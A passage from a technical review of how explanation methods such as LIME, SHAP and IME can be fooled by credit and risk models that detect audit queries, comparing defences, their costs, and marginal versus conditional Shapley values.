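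Testing for manipulation takes far fewer perturbations. On COMPAS, the variance of the CAD-Detect result levelled off above about 1,000 perturbations, whereas an explainer generates millions for the whole test set. An auditor who can run only a limited number of perturbations can use CAD-Detect first and filter individual explanations only if the result is suspicious.

Even if the auditor sends her queries slowly, an owner might notice a series of queries that all resemble one applicant. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore suggest, but do not test, mixing the queries for different applicants so that consecutive ones come from different neighbourhoods.

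### Real data and intermittent manipulation

Both procedures need a sample of real cases, which Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge can be expensive or hard to collect. Their own tests used the held-out part of each dataset, so the auditor's sample matched the model's training data unusually well. A sample from another region or year might contain different kinds of applicants, which could make an honest model's answers look strange. Sample size matters less. On COMPAS, the detector performed almost as well with 10 percent of the data as with most of it.

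The recorded answers can also be wrong. Under the SHAP attack on German Credit, agreement was 83 percent, so about one in six of the answers that define normal behaviour came from the recogniser's mistakes.

Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that manipulates only some of the time. They cite *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) as evidence that infrequent manipulation is hard to detect, but that study shows that weak manipulation is hard to detect and did not test rare manipulation. Schneider and colleagues altered explanations of text classifications for movie reviews and scientific abstracts, applying each alteration consistently but varying its strength. A detector trained on labelled examples rarely exceeded 60 percent accuracy when the alterations were very slight, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy exceeded 90 percent when the alterations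 were strong.

The effect on CAD-Detect is easy to estimate because $\Delta$ is a difference between two means. If only a share $q$ of the queries meets the manipulated behaviour, $\Delta$ moves roughly that fraction of the way from its honest to its manipulated value. For SHAP on COMPAS with one harmless feature, this gives

$$\Delta\approx-0.02+0.22\,q$$

With a threshold of 0.06, the test would miss manipulation that affects less than about 36 percent of the queries. If the manipulation is spread evenly, race would probably still rank first in most explanations. But if it is concentrated on a third of the applicants, it could hide race in all of their explanations without the pooled test detecting it. The auditor can reduce this risk by also averaging the scores for each applicant separately, which requires no extra queries.

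### Unusual answers from honest models

An unusual answer may be honest. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used conditional anomaly detection to find possible errors in the treatment of heart-surgery patients. Groups of three physicians reviewed 222 alerts, and a majority found 121 of them useful, including 66 of the 99 with the highest scores. One false alert concerned a patient who had not received heparin, a blood thinner normally given after such surgery. The patient was bleeding and had to return to the operating room, but only the written notes mentioned this. The study examined doctors' decisions rather than a model's answers, so its rates do not carry over to audits, but the example shows that a decision can look wrong because the detector lacks relevant information.

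In an audit, the filter can remove the answers that reveal how an unmanipulated model works. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, but the auditor's sample contains no such person. When the explainer adds a bankruptcy to an ordinary application, the model refuses it, although the bank approved all 15 of its neighbours. The refusal scores 0, the filter discards it, and the explanation gives bankruptcy no weight. The filter may likewise hide discrimination against a small minority if the auditor's sample includes nobody from that minority, even when the model's owner has not tried to hide it.

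Filtering can also remove queries close to a decision boundary, where real neighbours have received different answers. In the example with five neighbours, approval scored 0.33 and refusal 0.67, so CAD-Defend's listed threshold of 0.75 would reject both. The remaining queries would then come mainly from regions where the model gives everyone the same answer, but an explanation depends on seeing where the answer changes.

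Valko and colleagues discuss a related problem with inputs that lie far from all the others. The closest real cases may be too different for a fair comparison, but a detector can still be confident that the answer is wrong. KNN-CAD has no protection against this because its score is a ratio, so multiplying every distance in the example by ten leaves the approval's score at 0.33. Valko and colleagues instead connect every case to an extra neutral point by a weak link. The link hardly matters for a case with close neighbours, but for an isolated case it outweighs the distant neighbours and reduces the detector's confidence. They did not apply the method to manipulated models. An auditor who uses KNN-CAD can at least record the distance to the nearest real case and treat scores at large distances as uninformative.

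One sign of such damage appears in the LIME results on Communities and Crime, where filtering the honest model's answers lowered the rank correlation from 0.21 to 0.16. The attack with one harmless feature produced the same value without a defence. For the honest models on COMPAS and German Credit, the filter did not lower the correlation with either explainer.

### Multiplying LIME and SHAP

SHLIME, which Chauhan and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines two explanations without examining individual answers. Its basic version multiplies each feature's LIME attribution by its SHAP attribution to combine LIME's longer resistance with SHAP's more gradual decline.

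On COMPAS, the accuracy of the combined explanation stayed above 0.8 until the recogniser's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined more gradually than LIME's. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that SHLIME is more reliable than LIME or SHAP alone. However, they used recognisers built for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a recogniser built for the combination. They also did not test how well SHLIME explains models in general.

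The range in which SHLIME does best may matter little in practice. On all three datasets, an owner who expects LIME can easily learn to recognise its queries almost perfectly, which is past the point where SHLIME begins to decline.

Multiplying the scores can also hide bias that one method detects. Suppose that, for a manipulated model, LIME gives race a score of 0.02 and an irrelevant feature 0.40, while SHAP gives them 0.30 and 0.10. SHAP alone ranks race first, but the products are 0.006 and 0.040, so SHLIME ranks race second. SHLIME ranks race first only if SHAP favours race by a larger factor than LIME favours the irrelevant feature.

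The product also loses the direction of an effect. Shapley attributions can be negative, as they were for the refused woman in the earlier example, although Chauhan and colleagues describe SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1. Two negative attributions give a positive product, so a feature that counted against an applicant would appear to have helped her. Computing SHLIME already requires running both explainers, so an auditor could read their results side by side and see both the signs and the disagreement about race.

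## How the defences compare in robustness and cost

Most tests of a defence use one explainer on one or two manipulated models. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja more broadly combined LIME, SHAP and IME with three to five perturbation sources each, and tested every combination against recognisers trained on different sources. Studies of running time use only models that have not been manipulated, so an auditor who wants to weigh robustness against running time has to combine separate studies.

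### Robustness by perturbation source

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained each recogniser, a random forest, on 90 percent of the rows and explained the model's decisions on the other 10 percent. They trained the explainer's generator on the same 90 percent, which helps the owner, because a real auditor could train her generator on data that the owner has never seen. The biased rule used only the sensitive feature. The harmless rule used a column of random zeros and ones on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, and the loan rate as a percentage of income on German Credit.

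The table gives top-1 rates as fractions. In cells with two numbers, the first comes from a test in which the owner expected the explainer's standard perturbations. The second comes from the white-box setting, in which the recogniser was trained on perturbations from the same source the explainer used.

| Explainer | Perturbation source | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
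| LIME | standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | autoencoder | 0.676 / 0.492 | 0 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.26 |
| LIME | radial-basis network | 1.0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LIME | tree ensemble | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.92 | 0 / 0 |
| SHAP | standard | 0.426 | 0.099 | 0.18 |
| SHAP | autoencoder | 0.447 / 0.207 | 0.188 / 0.25 | 0.115 / 0.155 |
| SHAP | radial-basis network | 0.841 / 0.104 | 0.17 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SHAP | tree ensemble, global | 0.929 / 0.202 | 0.28 / 0 | 0.235 / 0 |
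| SHAP | tree ensemble, fill-in | 0.798 / 0.227 | 0.297 / 0 | 0.645 / 0.025 |
| IME | standard | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.075 |
| IME | autoencoder | 0.511 / 0.463 | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.17 |
| IME | tree ensemble, fill-in | 0.772 / 0.754 | 0.6 / 0.644 | 0 / 0 |

(For SHAP with the fill-in form, the recogniser had learned from the global form, so the second number is not fully white-box.)

Against an owner who expects standard perturbations, the tree ensemble looks like a nearly complete defence for LIME on COMPAS and German Credit, where it raises LIME's rate from 0 to 1.0. It also raises SHAP's rate on COMPAS from 0.426 to 0.929, but SHAP's rate on German Credit reaches only 0.28.

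The white-box results matter more for a defence that many auditors adopt, because owners would then train their recognisers on it. A defence's success can depend heavily on what the owner expects. With the radial-basis network as generator, LIME ranks the sensitive feature first in every COMPAS and German Credit explanation if the recogniser was trained on standard perturbations, and in none if it was trained on the generator's own samples. On German Credit, the rate is also 0 against a recogniser trained on tree-ensemble samples. In the white-box setting, LIME with the tree ensemble keeps rates of 1.0 on COMPAS and 0.92 on German Credit. SHAP with the tree ensemble falls to 0.202 on COMPAS, less than half the rate of ordinary SHAP, and to 0 on German Credit. For IME, the tree ensemble makes little difference on either dataset.

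An auditor usually doesn't know which source the owner expects, so she might judge each combination by its lowest rate across the recognisers. By this measure, LIME with the tree ensemble scores 1.0 on COMPAS and 0.92 on German Credit, ordinary IME scores 0.738 and 0.67, and ordinary SHAP scores 0.252 and 0. No combination scores above 0.18 on Communities and Crime.

### How much discrimination the owner gives up

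Ordinary SHAP unexpectedly had its lowest rate on COMPAS, 0.252, against a recogniser trained on tree-ensemble samples, compared with 0.426 against one trained on SHAP's own queries. This is probably because the model using the first recogniser discriminated against fewer people. Tree-ensemble samples resemble real rows so closely that the recogniser often misclassifies real defendants as perturbations, and the model then applies the harmless rule to them.

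In a follow-up experiment on COMPAS, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured how often the biased rule decided real held-out cases. The rule decided 98 percent of them when the recogniser had learned from LIME's standard noise, and 80 percent when it had learned from SHAP's standard queries. With the tree ensemble, the figures fell to 54 percent for LIME and 43 percent for SHAP.

The top-1 rate therefore counts some correct explanations as failures, because a correct explanation would not rank race first for a defendant whose result was decided by the random column. A perfect explainer would score only about 0.43 against the model prepared for SHAP with the tree ensemble and about 0.80 against the model prepared for ordinary SHAP. The observed rates, 0.202 and 0.426 respectively, are each roughly half of these maximum scores.

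The order reverses among the defendants whom the biased rule classified. Race ranked first for 41.7 percent of them with the tree ensemble and 25.0 percent with ordinary SHAP. When the harmless rule combined two random columns, the figures were 77.1 and 41.5 percent.

The worked example with race and an irrelevant feature suggests why SHAP still failed in most of these cases. If a recogniser could not tell generated rows from real ones, the model would apply the biased rule to the same share of both. If that share were 43 percent, the model would apply the harmless rule to more than half of the queries, which is enough to push race out of first place. SHAP could therefore fail this often even if the recogniser were little better than guessing.

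The follow-up also repeated the original white-box tests. The rate for ordinary SHAP fell from 0.426 to 0.220, while the rate for SHAP with the tree ensemble stayed almost the same, at 0.209. With about 617 defendants, the standard error from sampling is about two percentage points, so most of the drop must come from something else, such as retraining the recogniser. Slack and colleagues had found a rate of about 0.16 in their original attack on SHAP. The 0.426 figure, which makes the tree ensemble look harmful, is the highest of three results from very similar tests.

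In the repeat, LIME's rate with the tree ensemble fell from 1.0 to 0.746, or to 0.850 counting only defendants judged by the biased rule. IME's rate changed less. It was 0.767 with standard sampling, almost the same as before, and rose from 0.754 to 0.825 with the tree ensemble.

### Cautious and aggressive owners

The model applies the biased rule only if the recogniser gives the input at least a certain probability of being real. The owner can choose this threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiments above. A higher threshold hides the bias better, but the model then applies the biased rule to fewer real people.

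Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja repeated the COMPAS tests at five thresholds. They report how often the model applied the biased rule to real defendants and how often the explanation then ranked race first. The table uses these two figures to show the percentage of all defendants whom the model judged by race but whose explanation did not rank race first. It covers the white-box tests with one random column.

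| Explainer and source | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, standard | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 95 |
| LIME, tree ensemble | 0 | 0 | 8 | 28 | 14 |
| SHAP, standard | 52 | 58 | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| SHAP, tree ensemble | 4 | 15 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| IME, standard | 0 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 31 |
| IME, tree ensemble | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

An owner who picks the best threshold in the table can hide discrimination from ordinary LIME for all defendants, from ordinary SHAP for 60 percent and from ordinary IME for 31 percent. With the tree ensemble, these maximums fall to 28 percent for LIME, 29 percent for SHAP and 15 percent for IME. So better sampling helps all three explainers on COMPAS, even though it appeared to hurt SHAP in the first set of top-1 rates. The shares for IME are still rising at a threshold of 0.7, so the owner might hide more with a higher one.

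The table is less informative about whether an audit would notice the bias at all. At a threshold of 0.6, LIME with the tree ensemble did not rank race first for any defendant, although the model judged 28 percent of them by race, so an auditor could explain any number of cases without finding the bias. SHAP with the tree ensemble still ranked race first in 8 percent of all explanations at that threshold, and in 4 percent at 0.7. An auditor who explained 20 randomly chosen cases with SHAP would miss the bias completely with a probability of about 19 percent at 0.6 and 42 percent at 0.7.

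Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that the rates remain high enough to warn a regulator, especially for SHAP and IME with the tree ensemble. Their conclusion is convincing for IME, which ranked race first in 53 percent of all explanations even at 0.7. For SHAP, whether it holds depends on how many cases the auditor explains and how often race ranks first by chance for an honest model.

LIME's high rates at lower thresholds also have a drawback. In the repeat at 0.5, the published figures imply that LIME with the tree ensemble ranked race first for about 62 percent of the defendants whose outputs the random column had determined, compared with about 5 percent for SHAP with the tree ensemble. LIME fits its regression to generated cases from the whole population, so it partly describes how the model treats other people, whereas local accuracy ties SHAP's attributions to the defendant's own output.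 This difference may not matter to a regulator looking for bias anywhere in the model, but LIME could give the wrong answer to a defendant who wants to know what decided her own case.

### IME's lead and the failures on Communities and Crime

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja consider IME the most robust of the three explainers and recommend it for sensitive uses. With standard sampling, the results on COMPAS and German Credit clearly support this. But on Communities and Crime, IME scored 0.075 against a harmless rule with one random column, lower than SHAP's 0.18. Against a rule with two, IME scored 0.565 and SHAP 0.21.

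When LIME uses the tree ensemble, IME's lead is less clear. LIME did better than IME in the first white-box test on COMPAS and slightly worse in the repeat. On German Credit, LIME scored 0.92 and IME 0.67, a larger gap than sampling error would explain for 100 applicants, but this test was not repeated. Because the COMPAS results changed so much between tests, an auditor should not choose between the two methods on this basis alone.

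Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also conclude that adding the tree ensemble does not make IME less robust, which holds on COMPAS and German Credit but not on Communities and Crime with two random columns. There, IME's white-box rate dropped from 0.565 with standard sampling to 0.085 with the tree ensemble.

The autoencoder was usually the weakest generator on the other datasets, but on Communities and Crime with one random column it gave LIME its best white-box rate, 0.26, and raised IME's from 0.075 to 0.17. With two random columns, the white-box rates with the autoencoder fell to 0 for LIME and 0.05 for IME, so this advantage depends on the harmless rule.

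LIME with the tree ensemble scored 0 on Communities and Crime against every recogniser, including one trained on autoencoder samples. That recogniser detected LIME's ordinary noise so poorly that ordinary LIME scored 0.99 against it. Successful recognition may therefore not fully explain the zeros. As with CTGAN-LIME, the regression may have spread importance among correlated columns.

A later version of the experiment adds a synthetic table that could help separate these explanations. It has 2,000 rows and ten features drawn from a multivariate normal distribution. The covariance matrix is $\Sigma=V^{\top}V$, where $V$ is a triangular matrix of random whole numbers between −5 and 5, adjusted so that its diagonal is positive. The features are strongly correlated, but no group has to add up to a fixed total, so the table tests correlation without the exact rules that make Communities and Crime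 so difficult.

In the synthetic table, the outcome depends on a weighted sum of nine features and not directly on the sensitive one. Those nine are correlated with the sensitive feature, so even the harmless rule's output varies with it. An explainer that draws realistic samples might therefore assign the sensitive feature some importance without having detected the biased rule. The later version also examines how the new sampling affects explanation quality, how the generators differ and how cautious owners fare. Its overall conclusion is still that better sampling makes LIME and SHAP more robust, and that IME is the most robust of the three.

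### Changes to explanations of honest models

A defence can also change the explanations of models that nobody has manipulated. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained four ordinary classifiers on COMPAS and two other tabular datasets. They compared the attributions from each generator with those from standard sampling, averaging the absolute difference over features and cases.

The changes were considerable for LIME. With the tree ensemble, the average difference per feature on COMPAS was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the classifier. It was between 0.01 and 0.03 for SHAP with the global tree ensemble, and between 0.01 and 0.02 for IME. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja call the differences for SHAP and IME negligible.

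Such averages can hide sizeable changes in tables with many columns. Ionosphere, another of the tables, has 34 numerical features. For a random forest on this table, SHAP with the tree ensemble had an average difference of 0.0125 per feature, or 0.43 in total. If the forest's output lies between 0 and 1, the attributions for one case must sum to between -1 and 1, so a total change of 0.43 may not be negligible.

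Some of that change may be sampling noise. Two runs of standard SHAP can also disagree, as Hwang and colleagues showed for different background samples. To measure what a generator adds, an auditor should therefore run the standard explainer twice and compare the difference between those runs with the difference the generator makes. She should also compare the feature rankings, because an average doesn't show whether the top feature has changed.

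### Samples and queries

Generators can reduce the number of samples that IME needs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that IME needed 28 to 51 percent fewer samples with the tree ensemble than with standard sampling for eleven of twelve ordinary classifiers. The twelfth, a neural network on German Credit, needed none with standard sampling. For a random forest on COMPAS, the average fell from 45,372 samples to 26,960.

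The measured error rose in all eleven cases. For the forest on COMPAS, it went from 0.0049 to 0.0221. Part of the reason is the yardstick, because Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja took the correct values from IME with standard sampling. IME sets its number of samples according to how much the model's output varies between draws, following a formula by Štrumbelj and Kononenko:

$$m\approx\frac{z^2\sigma^2}{e^2}$$

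Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the differences IME records for a feature, $e$ is the error the auditor accepts, and $z$ depends on the confidence she wants. For the same $e$ and $z$, needing 41 percent fewer samples means the variance fell by about 41 percent. This is plausible because the fill-in form draws rows near the explained case, and nearby rows change the output less. The random error should then stay about the same, so most of the extra measured error probably comes from a difference in the quantity IME estimates. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja describe these results as preliminary.

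Each IME sample takes two queries. At one query per second, explaining the COMPAS forest's predictions for 20 defendants would take about 21 days with standard sampling and 12 days with the tree ensemble. LIME with its usual 5,000 perturbations would take about 28 hours, whether it used standard noise or a generator. Defences such as CAD-Defend, which discard answers after querying the model, need additional queries.

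The auditor also has to train the generator and draw the samples, but Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja do not report how long this took. They note that their tree ensemble runs in R and recommend rewriting it in a faster language. The tree ensemble and the radial-basis network worked with default settings, while the autoencoder needs tuning.

### Running times for conditional Shapley values

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy and processor time of about 20 methods. The study did not test manipulated models, but its results are relevant to defence because changes to a model's behaviour outside the real data cannot affect exact conditional Shapley values.

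The methods fall into two groups. Sampling methods fill in the hidden features many times and query the model on each result. Regression methods, like TabPFN described earlier, query the model once on each real training row and learn the rest from its outputs. The times in the table come from a simulation with eight features, 1,000 training rows and 250 explained cases, run on one laptop.

| Method | Training | Explaining 250 cases | Queries |
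|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal filling | 5 s | 36 min | 15.9 million |
| Matching real rows | 4 s | 9 min | fewer |
| Fitted Gaussian distribution | under 1 s | 37 min | 15.9 million |
| VAEAC | 56 s | 38 min | 15.9 million |
| Projection pursuit regression, one per feature set | 1 min 39 s | under 1 s | about 1,000 |
| Random forest, one per feature set | 59 min | 5 s | about 1,000 |
| Neural network, one for all feature sets | 7.5 h | 2 s | about 1,000 |

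(Projection pursuit regression adds up smooth curves, each a function of a different weighted sum of the features.)

Eight features form $2^8-2=254$ sets that are neither empty nor complete. Olsen and colleagues used 250 fillings for each set and each of the 250 cases, so the sampling methods required 15,875,000 queries. Querying the model took most of the time. VAEAC, for example, took about three minutes to generate its fillings and 35 minutes to query the model and average the outputs, so a faster generator would have saved little. The type of model made a much larger difference, since the same number of queries took about three seconds with a linear model and 40 minutes with a random forest.

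Each query is slower still for an outside auditor. At one query per second, 63,500 queries per case would take almost 18 hours, and 20 cases would take about 15 days. A regression method would need about 1,000 queries for the training rows and one for each explained case, or 17 minutes in total for the same 20 cases. On query time alone, regression is by far the better choice for an auditor with slow access to the model.

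The difficulty is the number of feature sets, which is about 33.6 million for the 25 features of German Credit. Fitting one regression for each set would take about 150 days of processor time at the speed of projection pursuit regression in the simulation. Fitting a single regression for all sets avoids this, but the version that Olsen and colleagues propose needs a training table with a copy of every row for every set. For a dataset with 14 features and 30,000 training rows, this came to 491 million rows, and the methods ran out of memory. An auditor of a model with many features would have to sample the sets or treat related features as one.

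Generators also differ in how many models they need. One VAEAC model can fill in any set of hidden features, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for these methods. Conditional inference trees need a separate model for each set and eventually become impractical.

### Accuracy and time on real data

On real data, nobody knows the true conditional expectation $v$, so Olsen and colleagues used the same measure as the TabPFN study, the squared gap between the model's output $f$ and the estimate $\hat v$. It works because

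$$\mathbb E\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr]$$

and the last term is the same for every method. The method with the smaller gap is therefore the more accurate one, and the difference between two gaps is the difference between their squared errors. But the size of a gap does not show how close an estimate is to the truth, and a ratio of two gaps has no clear meaning.

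The table gives the gap and processor time for three datasets. The abalone data describe shellfish. Adult, which comes from the 1994 US census, is the closest of the three to a credit audit. It covers 30,162 people, and its features include race and sex.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Red wine, 11 features | Adult, 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal filling | 8.68; 1.4 min | 0.145; 4.0 h | 0.041; 1.2 h |
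| VAEAC | 1.18; 2.6 h | 0.093; 6.2 h | 0.027; 5.5 days |
| Projection pursuit regression | 1.17; 2.3 min | 0.129; 25 min | 0.032; 14.5 days |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.19; 6.3 min | 0.082; 1.7 h | 0.026; 35 days |
| Random forest | 1.24; 1.2 h | 0.071; 9.4 h | 0.027; 99 days |

Olsen and colleagues ran the Adult experiments on a different computer, so the Adult times can be compared only with one another. They are also processor times, so a machine with many cores would finish sooner than they suggest.

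No method was best on all three datasets. On abalone, projection pursuit regression matched VAEAC's accuracy in about a seventieth of the time. On Adult, which has many more rows and feature sets, VAEAC was several times faster than the regressions and nearly as accurate as the best of them. Regressions did best when they had the same form as the audited model, for instance when a random forest was used to explain the random forest for the wine data. An auditor who doesn't know the model's form would have to try several regressions, although she can reuse the audited model's outputs for all of them.

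Tuning accounts for part of the processor time. Olsen and colleagues trained VAEAC for 200 passes through the data in the simulation and 10,000 on abalone. When they added the animal's sex as an eighth feature, they used 40,000 passes and the processor time rose from 2.6 to 11.8 hours, while the gap stayed at 1.18. Most regressions also needed tuning to be competitive, whereas the sampling methods ran without it, so the accuracy comparison slightly favours the regressions.

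Olsen and colleagues point out that the fillings do not depend on the model, so one set can be used to explain several models for the same data. A regulator who audits many banks could save time by reusing a set, but she would then send every bank the same queries. A bank that had recorded them in one audit could recognise them by exact match in the next, however realistic they were.

In 2026, Olsen and Christensen extended this comparison to TabPFN, a model that needs no training or tuning for each feature set. In a simulation with eight features, TabPFN was more accurate than the generators when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9. Methods that assumed a Gaussian distribution did better still, but the simulated data were Gaussian, and these methods became notably worse when the data followed a different distribution.

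Olsen and Christensen report that where another method was more accurate than TabPFN, the difference was marginal and TabPFN was much faster. The newest version they tested is available only for non-commercial use. When one TabPFN model covers all feature sets, its context has to hold examples for each. With eight features and a limit of 50,000 rows, that leaves about 197 examples per set, and the longer context slows down every prediction.

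### What nobody has compared

No experiment has given all the defences the same number of queries. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja do not report using the same number of samples for LIME, SHAP and IME, so part of IME's advantage could come from using more. No one has tested the tree ensemble, CTGAN-LIME, Neighbourhood SHAP, CLIME and CAD-Defend against the same manipulated models. Their separate tests used different recognisers and sometimes different versions of the data. For instance, LIME's white-box rate on German Credit was 0.92 with the tree ensemble and 0.29 with filtered CTGAN samples, but the two experiments used different numbers of features.

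Repeated runs are also missing. The three results for ordinary SHAP on COMPAS (0.16, 0.22 and 0.43) have a standard deviation of about 0.14. If that is typical, estimating an average rate with a standard error of five percentage points would take about eight runs. Three results from two research groups indicate the variation only roughly, but they show that a single run is not enough to establish a difference of ten or twenty percentage points.

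The owners in these tests were also fairly simple. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used only random forests as recognisers and trained each on one perturbation source. An owner who did not know the auditor's method could train on several sources, which might remove much of the benefit of an unexpected generator. The biased rule always depended on the sensitive feature alone. A real credit model would combine gender with income and debts, so a correct explanation might not rank gender first even without manipulation.

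The comparisons rely on a few old datasets. Communities and Crime describes the United States in the 1990s, German Credit has only 1,000 applicants, and Chauhan and colleagues still used COMPAS alone in 2025. Newer generators have so far appeared mainly in studies of accuracy or image quality. No published comparison with the older generators has tested TabPFN or the image samplers of Ademi and colleagues against a manipulated model. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja list text, images, graphs and tables with missing values as untested. For those kinds of data, an auditor has arguments for realistic perturbations but no measured top-1 rates to weigh against the computation they require.

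## What realistic perturbations change in the meaning of an attribution

The choice of perturbation distribution also determines what an attribution measures. Marginal and conditional Shapley values can therefore differ even when the model was not built to manipulate explanations and the auditor has unlimited data and queries. Many papers call marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational". An auditor has to know which of the two she has computed before she can tell whether a zero for race is reassuring.

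### A feature and its exact copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a small model. It has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. For the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two features.

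| Filling | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{x_1\})$ | $v(\{x_2\})$ | $v(\{x_1,x_2\})$ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rows differ only in $v(\{x_2\})$. Marginal filling keeps $x_2=1$ and draws $x_1$ from all cases, so half of its queries are the combination (0,1), which never occurs. Conditional filling draws $x_1$ only from cases with $x_2=1$, all of which have $x_1=1$. Knowing the copy $x_2$ is then as informative as knowing the original $x_1$, so the two features share the attribution.

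Now let $x_1$ be an applicant's race and $x_2$ her neighbourhood, in a completely segregated town. If the bank's model uses only race, the conditional value of race is 0.25, half its marginal value. It is also 0.25 if the model uses only the neighbourhood, so an auditor who sees only conditional values cannot tell whether the model uses race or neighbourhood.

More copies reduce race's attribution further. With nine exact copies, each of the ten columns gets 0.05. An owcould exploit this by adding columns that correlate with race but the model ignores, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with such columns left out or grouped with race.

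Imperfect copies have a weaker effect. If the neighbourhood matches race for 90 percent of people, the conditional values at (1,1) are 0.3 for race and 0.2 for the unused neighbourhood. When a model makes a yes-or-no decision by race alone, knowing race determines the output, so exact conditional values never give another feature more credit than race, and a perfect copy gets equal credit.

Scores are not protected in this way. Taufiq and colleagues simulated two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs the first feature. Under conditional values, the unused feature ranked highest in more than 30 percent of 500 cases. The exact share for this distribution is 32 percent, so the result was not an estimation error.

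LIME divides credit differently because it fits a regression. If $x_2$ matches $x_1$ in 90 percent of the generated samples, a regression without a penalty gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 1 and $x_2$ a coefficient of 0, as in the model itself. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit equally well, and the penalty determines the split. A Lasso may keep either column, while a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, splits the credit equally.

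### Using a feature and depending on it

A model uses race if changing race alone can change its output. Its decisions depend statistically on race if they differ on average between races, for whatever reason. In the earlier example with ten past applicants, the bank looks only at home ownership, so it does not use gender, but it approves far more men than women. Both of gender's values for the refused woman are therefore correct. The marginal value is zero because the bank does not use gender, and the conditional value is −0.15, which is half the gap between the women's approval rate and the overall rate.

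It would be convenient to have one attribution method with three properties:

- The attributions add up to the output minus the average.
- A feature that the model does not use gets zero.
- The attributions depend only on the model's behaviour on real inputs, so a scaffolding attack cannot change them.

No method can have all three properties when $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. For example, one bank's model outputs $x_1$ and another's outputs $x_2$. The models agree on every real input, so the third property requires identical attributions for both. The second requires zero for the feature each model ignores, which is $x_2$ at the first bank and $x_1$ at the other. Both features would then get zero at both banks, but the first property requires their attributions to add up to 0.5. Marginal values lack the third property, and conditional values lack the second.

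The example also makes it hard to distinguish a proxy from a deception. A bank's model could decide by race when race and neighbourhood match, and by neighbourhood when they don't. This is a scaffolding attack, but its output equals $x_2$ for every possible input. No query can distinguish it from an honest model that reads only the neighbourhood, so an auditor would need the code or evidence of the bank's intentions.

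### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To measure the effect of one input, an experimenter sets it and leaves the others alone. Typing "woman" into the gender field does not change the home-ownership field, so the other fields should keep their overall distribution, as they do under marginal filling. On this view, Kernel SHAP computes the right quantity, and the conditional definition it is meant to approximate is wrong. Janzing and colleagues therefore object to the work of Aas and colleagues, who tried to approximate the conditional value more closely.

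Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models on simulated data and smartphone-sensor data, took each feature's coefficient times its deviation from the mean as its true contribution, and found that marginal values came closer to it. For a linear model, however, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison was bound to favor marginal values.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, start from the requirement that a feature the model doesn't use should get an attribution of zero. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional Shapley values. They warn that in a fairness audit, such a result could lead someone to believe that a model is sensitive to a feature it ignores.

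They also show that conditional values are fragile when computed from exact matches in a table. If each of an applicant's values is unique, fixing any one feature leaves only her own row as a match. Every feature then gets the same attribution, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten attributions identical. Counting near matches as well avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear way to choose the threshold. This objection is about how the values are estimated, so it is weaker if an auditor has a good data generator or a good regression.

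The reply to the causal argument is that an auditor can submit the combination (0,1), but the model's output may be worthless. No applicant ever receives that output, training did not determine it, and the owner can set it to anything without changing any real decision. For this reason, Taufiq and colleagues reject queries outside the data, even though they accept the causal account of what it means to fix a feature.

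### The case for conditional values

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional values. According to Taufiq and colleagues, they object to marginal values because these depend on how a model behaves where there are no data. Frye and colleagues avoid this by training a second model to predict the audited model's output when some features are masked.

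*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas and colleagues made a related argument for risk management, in which they held that marginal filling can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. In the exact-copy example, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, a model that outputs $10x_1-9x_2$ gives the same result as $x_1$ on every real input, always 0 or 1. At (1,1) its marginal values are 5 and −4.5, although no real output differs from the average by more than 0.5. The conditional values are again 0.25 each.

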